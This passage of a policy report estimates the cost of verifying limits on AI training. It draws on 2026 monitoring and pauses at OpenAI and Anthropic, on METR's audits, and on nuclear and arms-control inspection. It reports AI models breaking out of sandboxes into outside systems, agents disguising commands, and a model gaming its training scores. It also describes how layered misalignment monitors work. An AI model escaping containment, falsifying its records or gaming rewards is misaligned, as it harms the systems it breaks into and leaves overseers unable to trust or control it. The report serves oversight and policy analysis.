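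The Oxford Martin School estimates a few years, which is less optimistic than Cankaya's goal. Baker and colleagues credit the school's report, by Ben Harack and colleagues, with an option that needs less new technology, in which volunteer auditors examine secret material while physically isolated. Governments could probably arrange that sooner than a new proof system, but they would have to pay the auditors to stay isolated for as long as the secrets mattered.

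## What monitoring and pauses have cost AI developers

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their own training and published some of the costs. Their figures come from work at the frontier, while most estimates of verification costs come from small tests and budgets worked out on paper. But both companies were monitoring their own models, not trying to prove anything to an outside verifier.

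OpenAI's slowdown followed two events. In July, models it was testing broke out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, early results suggested that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself.

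*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and greatly expanded its monitoring. It had never before paused any of its development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

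### How the monitoring works

The monitoring checks for dangerous behaviour while a model is working, for example when it runs code or uses other tools during training. Activation classifiers, which are small detectors, first read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. They examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as data theft or unauthorised access. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) lists four automated layers (probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response.

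OpenAI estimates that all this uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the share varies a lot from one workload to another. It has to run the detectors on everything, but they are probably cheap, because the model has already computed the activity they read. An investigator has to read a long record and reason about it, which can take as much computing as the original session. If the detectors cost c₀, and each later stage i receives a share sᵢ of the work and spends cᵢ times the computing of the original, then

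overhead = c₀ + s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …

The overhead of monitoring depends heavily on the share of sessions that the detectors flag. As an invented example, suppose that the detectors add 1% to the computing used by the sessions, that 10% of sessions go to a reviewer that uses as much computing as the session did, and that 1% go to an investigator that uses nine times as much. The overhead is then 1% + 10% + 9% = 20%. If the detectors flagged half as many sessions, and half as many reached the investigator, it would fall to 10.5%. The developer could get this saving by making the detectors less sensitive, at the risk of missing more real problems.

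OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a possible problem. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule makes the developer bear the cost of unexplained alerts, which stop the work even if they later turn out to be harmless. The rule also requires staff at all hours. Keeping one person from each of the three teams on duty day and night would take about 13 employees working ordinary weeks. OpenAI could manage with fewer if they were only on call, but it has not said how often the system pages them.

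### What the 20% covers

The 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. In August that meant reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing this was. The overhead on a whole run is

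0.20 × (monitored inference / total computing)

Pre-training involves almost no inference, so monitoring of this kind would add very little to the cost of the $100 million reference run, which is nearly all pre-training. Reinforcement learning involves much more inference because the model writes its own answers. The table adds a reinforcement-learning stage to the reference run, on the assumption that generating answers uses half of that stage's computing and that every answer is monitored.

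| Spending on reinforcement learning | Cost of monitoring | Share of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | 1.7% |
| $100 million | $10 million | 5% |
| $300 million | $30 million | 7.5% |

Under these assumptions, the share stays below 10% however large the reinforcement-learning stage becomes. It would be higher if generating answers took more than half the computing, as it may when models work on long tasks with many steps. Evaluations would also raise it.

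The 20% is not directly comparable with the 2–10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues budget for verifying a training run. Their budget is for verifying pre-training with evidence that an outsider can check. OpenAI's monitoring mostly covers later stages and helps the company find out what its own models are doing. It would not reveal that a developer had exceeded a compute cap or trained on forbidden data. A developer that had agreed to limits on both pre-training and its models' behaviour might have to pay for both systems.

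If the agreed constraint were instead that developers monitor all reinforcement learning on advanced models, the 20% would be the overhead of complying, and proving compliance would add to it. A verifier would need evidence that the monitor ran on every session, that nobody altered its alerts afterwards, and that the developer had declared all its runs. The detailed records that monitoring already produces would save some of this work, but opening them to outsiders would expose valuable research.

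The companies' statements so far are also hard to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by a researcher who worked on the outside evaluator METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute. The 20% figure, for example, is a rounded average over unnamed workloads, and it dates from the first weeks of a system that OpenAI was still expanding.

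### Stopping and restarting at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the service that runs code in isolated containers during training on 20 July. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions, and the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Between then and 6 August, most of the computing used for reinforcement-learning experiments with Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

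Engineers then reviewed the paused workloads one at a time. Some could safely restart under the new controls, while others needed changes first. The company required stronger isolation for model-written code, cut off risky workloads from the internet, and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to safer environments, with safety research first in the queue. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures for the work, cost or delays.

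The closest available figure to a price for monitoring or pauses is an outside estimate of what an investigation cost. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If they are right, the investigation may have cost as much as verifying an entire $100 million training run would.

A second stoppage followed in September, after an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story from 23 October, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, with internet access barred. Reuters dates the incident to 2 September, so the halt lasted at most about four weeks. The story does not mention the large run that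 OpenAI had put on hold in August, and the restart alone does not show whether that run went ahead.

### What Anthropic stopped

Shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused some work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

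*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, after incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model works on it, and a way of scoring the result. Engineers used the pause to build a classifier to detect escape attempts. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review or a newer version of the classifier.

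The company had already slowed down twice that year for a different reason. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had begun to earn high scores without properly doing its tasks. The engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the problem, changed the environments and resumed training. Without that checkpoint they would have lost more of the run, so some of the storage that a verifier asks for is also useful to the developer.

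In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its automated checks had been flagging faulty environments faster than people could deal with them. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and readmitted each one only after someone had fixed it. Training could continue, so the main costs were staff time and researchers' postponed improvements. A verifier that required approval for every change to a training run would impose similar costs and would need enough reviewers to keep up.

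Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, while product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If an engineer costs the company $400,000 a year, three months of work by 150 engineers costs $15 million. Only part of that was spent on controlling training, because the project covered the whole company's defences. The headcount is one of the few public figures on staffing, and the estimate based on it suggests that wages can cost as much as the extra computing.

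Anthropic gives no overhead percentage for its monitoring, so there is nothing to set beside OpenAI's 20%.

### The price of idle chips

Neither company has published what its pauses cost, but the reference run gives a sense of scale. Suppose its 16,384 chips stood idle for two weeks, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each:

16,384 chips × 14 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $11.0 million

That is more than the $10 million upper end of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' main budget for verifying the same run. At this price the cluster costs about $790,000 a day, so the budget's $2–10 million range equals the cost of leaving it idle for between two and a half and thirteen days. A checking system with a 2% overhead would cost the developer twice as much if it also stopped the run for two and a half days. Anthropic's three lost days of training would have cost $2.4 million on a cluster of this size.

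The loss depends heavily on the price per chip-hour. Spreading the reference run's $100 million budget over 67 days gives about $3.80 per chip-hour, which raises the two-week loss to $21 million. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value while idle. If each chip costs $30,000, the figure Baker and colleagues use, and is written off over four years, two idle weeks would cost $4.7 million, not counting the building or the network.

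All of these figures are calculated as if the chips sat idle, but chips rarely stay idle for long. According to unusually precise data published by OpenAI, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the company restricted Astra on 7 August, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

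Chips that move to other work recover part of the loss, depending on how useful that work is. If a share u of them move, and their new work is worth v times as much as the old, the remaining loss is

idle cost × (1 − u × v)

| What happens to the chips | Loss at $2 an hour | Loss at $3.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All stay idle | $11.0 million | $20.9 million |
| 85% move to equally valuable work | $1.7 million | $3.1 million |
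| 85% move to work worth half as much | $6.3 million | $12.0 million |

The last row is probably more realistic than the middle one, because a developer normally uses its chips for the most valuable work first. OpenAI's data counts chips but doesn't measure the value of their work, and it covers only one week at one company. The 85% describes only the August restriction, which affected one class of model. When OpenAI shut down a service that many teams depended on in July, reinforcement-learning computing fell sharply, so there was evidently less other work for the chips to do.

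### Delay and competition

Moving the chips does not bring the delayed model out sooner. If a model would earn $1 billion a year and a two-week delay removed two weeks of sales, the developer would lose $38 million, far more than the idle chips cost. It would lose much less if customers waited or kept using an older model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

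Competition makes delay more damaging to a developer. Nick Moës, director of the policy organisation The Future Society, warns in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down alone. He concludes that a pause can last only if the whole industry joins it. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have signed a letter urging companies and governments to pace development jointly, and Anthropic says it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for doing so.

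A joint pause would remove much of the competitive loss but could leave more chips idle. OpenAI was able to reassign its chips so quickly because it restricted only one class of model and continued the rest of its research. If an agreement capped a company's total training compute, that other work would count toward the cap too, and the loss would be closer to the first row of the table. A narrower agreement would cost the developer less, but the verifier would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one on the same chips, which is much harder than confirming that they are idle.

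## What outside auditing of AI developers costs

OpenAI and Anthropic already had the records they needed to monitor their own models. An outside auditor has to obtain such records, learn how the company produced them and decide how much to trust them. The most detailed public figures on what this costs come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. It sent investigators to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

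### Six days at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Two work for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the company under investigation therefore supplied the main tool.

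Computing probably cost more than wages. At $400,000 a year each, the figure used above for Anthropic's engineers, three investigators working full time for the four weeks before publication would cost about $92,000. The credits are valued at what a customer would pay, so supplying them presumably cost OpenAI less. Even at full price, they equal 3–10% of the $4–15 million in computing that experts think OpenAI used for its own inquiry.

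The original plan was a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which recorded individual AI agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of intrusion. After a draft of the report described the gaps in this set, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a broader set of 1,196, and they revised their findings substantially. When the developer selects the data, an auditor may need another visit each time the selection proves too narrow, and the developer's staff have to search again.

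OpenAI also set limits on the work. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which the company had locked away, or take data directly from its infrastructure. They had agreed to answer seven questions about a period of 18 days, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

### Why automated review is expensive

The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, the set held 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly five billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read it all.

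AI agents did most of the reading. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, one pass through 6.5 billion tokens costs $13,000, so $400,000 pays for about 30 passes. The team could easily use these up, because every new question, better prompt or extra batch of data can require another pass. The reviewing agents also managed layers of other agents, which used more tokens. OpenAI at first limited the team to 40 million tokens a minute, so one pass would take almost three hours. By the last visit it had raised the limit to 400 million, which cuts the time to 16 minutes.

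Even if tokens were cheaper, investigators would still have to check the results. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and Wijk and colleagues found serious mistakes in it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

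Some of the records were false too. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one command as another, apparently as a small test of the technique. The investigators could check for missing records much more easily. They drew 100 random messages from the board the agents used to communicate and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity.

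A verifier could check a compute cap from chip-hours, without reading transcripts. Checking a rule about what a model may practise would mean reading the attempts it learns from in reinforcement learning, which are transcripts of this kind. This would bring similar kinds of reading costs, but over far more text than one incident produced.

### The price of a longer investigation

A two-month investigation of about 40 working days would use $2.7 million in credits at the average daily rate of those six days. The rate probably rose as OpenAI raised the token limit. If it rose in proportion to the limit, the last two days used about $130,000 each, and 40 such days would use $5.2 million.

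Some useful experiments would add to that cost. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, try to reproduce its behaviour and search the training data for similar cases. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which the developer trains a model without certain data to see whether its behaviour changes. Each test at 1% of the reference run's scale would cost about $1 million. A few of them could cost more than all the reading, and the developer would probably have to run them on its own chips.

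Other outside checks have needed few people. METR lists a three-week test of part of Anthropic's internal monitoring by one employee in March 2026, and a three-week test of OpenAI's by two people, announced in October. At $400,000 a year each, their wages would come to about $23,000 and $46,000. Both tests found new weaknesses. A permanent team would cost more, but five people working at one developer all year would cost only $2 million in wages, or 2% of the reference run's budget.

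No commercial auditor or government institute seems to have published the price of a full audit of a frontier developer. METR's funding gives a rough idea of what a leading evaluator can spend. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, which is less than the cost of the reference run. Only part of that money is available for audits, because it also has to pay for research on AI capabilities and monitoring.

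### What the auditor sees and what the public learns

In the least demanding kind of audit, the auditor only reads what the company has written. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. Such a review takes little of the developer's time and can show whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but the reviewers have to accept the evidence as given.

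An auditor with deeper access can test the evidence but may be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of a redacted audit have to trust the auditor where they would otherwise have trusted the company, so the auditor's independence matters more.

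The same problem would affect a verified constraint on training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish. A verifier of a compute cap would need that information, but could probably publish little more than whether the developer had complied.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements give less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Evaluators also need time and money to make good use of their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators have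 too few resources or if developers ignore their findings.

Cotra raises a more basic objection, that the science can't yet support the audits people are discussing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor of a general safety claim has to develop methods while judging the evidence, which makes the cost of the audit hard to predict. The cost of auditing a compute cap or a ban on certain data is much easier to predict, because the developer and the auditor can agree beforehand on what would count as a violation.

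### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. It gives the auditor more private information, relies less on the company's claims and covers risks across the whole organisation.

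Auditors at the upper levels take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine the full range of its systems and procedures. At AAL-4, they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and trial audits to make them affordable.

For a compute cap, the first level might mean reading the developer's totals and asking how it calculated them. At the second level, the auditor might compare those totals with logs, chip assignment records and staff interviews. Most of the extra cost would be staff time on both sides, plus secure rooms or computers for the private material. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to show that the logs were genuine and covered every chip. Replay, network taps and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to help show this.

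Only AAL-4 is enough against the kind of calculating cheat that Shavit planned for. Such a developer could probably pass today's audits while cheating, so the modest wages of today's auditors are a poor guide to the price of strict verification.

### How often to audit

Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would expire automatically when they were no longer met.

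An expiry rule makes frequent changes expensive. Each change Meta made to the data mixture during Llama 3's pre-training could have caused a finding about the data to expire. Meta would then have had to pay for another review, go without a valid finding, or use software to check each change as it happened.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine the same choice for audits inside a company in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. An internal audit team reports to the board and, at least in principle, can see everything. It works for the developer, so it cannot replace an outside verifier, but it could keep records that spare an outsider some work. They compare three kinds of audit:

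| What the audit examines | Cost to the organisation | Disruption to releases | How fast the findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, such as tests for dangerous abilities | High | High | Fast |
| The systems around it, such as logs and access controls | Medium | Medium | At a medium rate |
| Governance, such as who may approve a release | Low | Low | Slowly |

The most expensive audits therefore also need repeating most often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit's findings could be three releases out of date before the next audit. Checking a training constraint would mostly involve logs and access controls, which puts it in the middle row. It would move towards the top row if the auditor also had to test the model.

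More frequent audits keep the findings relevant, but they also interrupt the people doing the work. Continuous auditing can avoid much of the interruption if software collects the evidence automatically, since engineers no longer have to answer the same requests every few months. In exchange, the developer has to build the software and update it whenever the training system changes. If it costs B to build, lasts L years and needs U a year in upkeep, it is cheaper than n manual audits a year at a cost of c each when

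n × c > B/L + U

Suppose, as an invented example, that a manual audit costs $100,000, and that the software costs $1 million to build, lasts four years and needs $250,000 a year in upkeep. The software then costs $500,000 a year, so it saves money for a company that needs more than five audits a year. A company that needs only one governance audit a year would do better with a manual audit. In a 90-day training run, weekly checks alone would mean about 13 audits, so the software would cost far less.

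Actual outside audits are much less frequent than that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. METR thanked staff at all four companies for their substantial effort on a process with no established template. Some of that effort was needed only to set up the process, so a second round should take less.

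### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, two proposals set out a more regular check based on how a company divides up its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors to verify the reports. The aim is "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI.

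*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure. For every workload, the company logs the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research, it also logs the code, the datasets and any further jobs the work started. For answers to customers, it also logs the transcript, unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it.

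The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and people sort the workloads by whether they help make models more capable, and the company estimates how much computing capacity sat idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it classed as not improving capabilities. It picks these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor verifies the result.

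Building the log and agreeing on the categories are mostly one-off costs, but classification, reporting and auditing recur with every disclosure. A company that reports on 30 projects every two weeks would write 780 descriptions a year. If each takes an engineer half a day to write and an auditor half a day to check, the work takes 780 days a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs. At $400,000 per job, that is $1.4 million a year. The auditor would also have to follow up discrepancies, and a large company might need far more people to sort its workloads.

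If the company has mislabelled 10% of the computing in this category, the 30 projects in one report have a 96% chance of including a mislabelled one. If it has mislabelled 2%, the chance is 45% for one report but passes 95% after five reports, or ten weeks. These figures come from the sampling formula and assume that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project from its description. But Dean and Larsen admit that research that improves capabilities is hard to define and that many cases are borderline.

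The auditor also has to look for computing missing from the log, which Lifland considers necessary for almost any limit on AI development. Even if a rule only required safety monitoring, the company could switch the monitoring off for unlogged computing. Finding hidden chips requires an inventory and probably inspections, which would add to the $1.4 million. But the same inventory and log could support several constraints, so each additional constraint should cost less to verify.

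Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could withstand a company trying hard to get around it. Such a company could use computing that isn't in its own log, or classify research as something else, without anyone explicitly lying. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even against such a company.

That would be accurate enough to detect a large change in a company's priorities. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of computing without pacing and 20% with it. But if the error is 6% of all computing, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could misreport the use of 60,000 of them, enough to complete the reference run in about 18 days. Verifying a compute cap on a single training run would still require evidence from the run itself.

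## What other inspected industries paid, and who paid

Outside auditing of AI developers is only a few years old, so nobody knows what continuous checking costs over a decade or two. Regulators and treaty inspectors have longer experience with power stations, nuclear plants, missile factories, chemical weapons and fishing boats. In several of these cases governments have tried both continuous and periodic checks, and they have divided the cost in very different ways.

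### Power-station chimneys

Coal-fired power stations offer the most direct price comparison. US rules limit the fine particles in their smoke, which carry toxic metals such as arsenic and lead. For years, owners could show compliance with either a monitor that measures the particles continuously or stack tests, in which a team samples the chimney every three months. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) decided to require the monitor. The first row of the table gives its cost estimates, and the other rows follow from its figures.

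| | Continuous monitor | Quarterly stack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per generating unit per year | $72,325 | $60,270 |
| Time measured per year | 8,760 hours | 36 hours |
| Cost per 15 minutes measured | $2.06 | $419 |

Each quarterly test consists of three runs of three hours each, so the tests cover 0.4% of the year. The monitor costs 20% more than the tests and supplies 243 times as much data.

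One 585-megawatt unit had both stack tests and a monitor. Its emissions were so low that it needed a stack test only once every three years, and the test it reported in February 2021 found 0.0017 pounds of particles per million British thermal units of heat. Over the next two years, the monitor's 30-day average reached 0.015, about nine times as much, and its average for a single day reached 0.100. For 2022, emissions calculated from the monitor's readings were about 2.5 times as high as those calculated from the test. The year's total was still well within the stricter limit that EPA was introducing. At another unit, the monitor read lower than the test for long periods, so a stack test can either understate or overstate emissions.

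In February 2026, under a new administration, the agency reversed its decision. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) restores owners' choice and estimates that this will save $2.9 million a year from 2030. That is about 4% of the repeal's total estimated savings, and most of the rest comes from dropping tighter limits on pollution.

EPA reasoned in part that the earlier cost comparison no longer held, because the stricter limit had required longer stack tests and returning to the old limit made them cheaper again. The agency also argued that operators already track voltages and pressures that reveal a failing filter, and that most plants emit less than the limit allows. Opponents replied that these readings show that something is wrong but not how much pollution has escaped, and that constant measurement deters negligence and fraud. Industry commenters had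 estimated a much larger cost gap than EPA did, with a monitor costing $92,900 to $154,600 a year at some units and stack tests costing $24,000 to $32,000.

If the monitor costs 20% more than the tests, it looks worth the price. The owner benefits too, since EPA calculated in 2024 that avoiding three hours of downtime a year would offset the cost. The case is much weaker if the monitor costs three to six times as much, because the remaining danger is small. EPA estimates that the highest cancer risk from these metals at any coal plant is 0.3 in a million. EPA never put a dollar value on the extra information, so its two decisions rest on different judgements about what that information is worth.

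Logging a training run is similarly expensive to set up, and each extra reading costs almost nothing. But a chimney monitor can serve for years, while a developer may have to adapt its logging for every run. Power stations also have to meet an average over 30 days, so a brief spike can be within the limit, whereas even brief use of banned data is a violation.

EPA also restored a policy that reduces testing for units with low emissions. A unit that stays below half the limit for three years can switch to one test every three years, at 8–10% of the cost of quarterly testing. The 585-megawatt unit was on this schedule when its emissions rose. A developer's clean record would be an even weaker reason to relax the checks, because each run has new code and data, and a single violation may be enough for the developer's purpose.

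### Plutonium plants

Continuous inspection costs far more when it requires people. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into bombs. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement sets a ceiling on routine inspection at each site. For an ordinary reactor, the ceiling is 50 person-days a year. For a large plant that handles plutonium, it is

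D = 30 × √E

person-days a year, where E is the yearly throughput or the inventory in kilograms of plutonium, whichever is greater.

Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, therefore has a ceiling of roughly 2,700 person-days of inspection a year, 54 times that of a reactor. Staffing one post around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 1,095 person-days a year, so the IAEA could keep two inspectors there at all hours. The ceiling rises with the square root of throughput, so a plant with twice the throughput has a ceiling only 41% higher.

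The plant needs so much inspection because a dangerous amount of plutonium is tiny compared with what flows through it. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, a thousandth of Rokkasho's planned yearly output. If measurements are off by 1%, the yearly accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) traces the problem back to a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that US companies built in the 1970s to handle five tonnes of spent fuel a day. About 1% of spent fuel is plutonium, so Barnwell, which never went into commercial service, would have processed six bombs' worth every day.

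At a reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and leave seals and cameras in place until the next visit, so routine visits are good value. At a large reprocessing plant, continuous inspection is probably the only kind worth paying for.

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which operates Rokkasho, avoided some of the cost. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes how the company planned for inspection while designing the plant and split the signals from its own instruments so that inspectors received a copy. The inspectors needed fewer instruments of their own, but they had to authenticate the signals because the equipment belonged to the company they were checking. A developer could likewise share the logs it already keeps, if the verifier could detect tampering.

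Much of the cost came early. According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the site since 2005. Twenty years later, the plant had still not begun commercial operation.

Inspectors are also a small part of the staff that inspection requires. According to the Nuclear Material Control Center's *Human and Financial Resources*, the body that carries out inspections and analyses samples for Japan's national safeguards system, at Rokkasho and elsewhere, has 160 staff and a budget of $30 million a year, but only 30 qualified inspectors. The others include 40 chemists and 15 people who process information. The budget comes to $1 million a year per inspector. At that rate, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's plan would cost $232 million a year.

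Japan pays for this national system, and its plant operators pay for their own compliance. The IAEA pays its own inspectors and covers any extra measurements they request. Most of its regular budget comes from member states, which contribute on a scale based on the one the United Nations uses, so richer countries pay more. Japan's share is about 7%, so other countries, including some with no nuclear industry, pay most of what the IAEA spends at Rokkasho. Sharing the cost makes sense, even if charging the host directly might look fairer, because every member benefits from knowing where the plutonium is and a host that paid the inspectors could threaten to withhold the money.

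The smaller a violation can be and still be dangerous, the more inspection a rule needs. A compute cap may therefore need only light checking, while a ban on certain data needs something closer to the intensive inspection of Japan's Rokkasho nuclear reprocessing plant.

Nuclear material accounting applies only partly to AI training. When plutonium goes missing, the plant's books show a gap, even if it is hard to measure. Missing chip-hours leave a similar gap. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory will show a loss.

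### Missile factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of US and Soviet land-based missiles. It also allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's factories. US inspectors watched an assembly plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and also assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, and they could look inside eight canisters a year. An X-ray scanner later let them measure a missile's second stage without opening its railcar. Constant monitoring was valuable because even twenty 24-hour surprise visits a year would have left the gate unwatched for the other 345 days.

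It also took a long time to set up. The treaty came into force in June 1988, but installation wasn't complete until January 1990, partly because of a dispute over the scanner. Eight consecutive 67-day training runs would fit in those 19 months.

Who paid depended on the type of inspection. For an ordinary visit, which brought at most ten people for a day or so, the host provided meals, lodging and transport. For the permanent watch, the inspecting side paid for its inspectors' stay and for any buildings the host put up at its request. The US government built a $1.6 million housing complex near Magna for the Soviet inspectors, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and the Soviet Union had to pay for it. The rule gave each side a reason to ask only for scrutiny it valued.

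The rule also seemed fair because each side had a gate to watch. Two countries that agreed to limit AI training could adopt the same rule. If a company and a regulator adopted it, the regulator would pay the whole cost, because the company has nothing of the regulator's to inspect.

In 1991 the two countries signed START, a broader treaty on long-range weapons. *Making the World Safer*, by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), describes permanent monitoring under START at two former Soviet sites and one American one. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) had forecast what this and four other accords would cost the United States, in 1990 dollars:

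| Accord | One-time cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| START | $410 million to $1.83 billion | $100–390 million |
| Conventional forces in Europe | $105–780 million | $25–100 million |
| Two nuclear test treaties | $85–200 million | $50–100 million |
| US–Soviet chemical weapons agreement | $45–220 million | $15–70 million |

START was the most expensive, partly because of the continuous monitoring of factories, although the forecast doesn't list that cost separately. The ranges are wide because the number of inspections and the amount of equipment each side would destroy were uncertain. The estimates cover the full economic cost, including aircraft and soldiers that the military was already paying for.

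These sums were small compared with the cost of the weapons. The Congressional Budget Office expected START and the European treaty together to cut US defence spending by at least $9 billion a year, so their yearly running costs would equal 1–5% of the savings. A compute cap might also save a developer money, but a developer that would rather have spent the money on a larger model won't see this as a benefit.

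### Why New START did without the gate

Gate monitoring under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired. Under START, Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, had no permanent monitoring of factories. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant. Each missile carried a unique identifier, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

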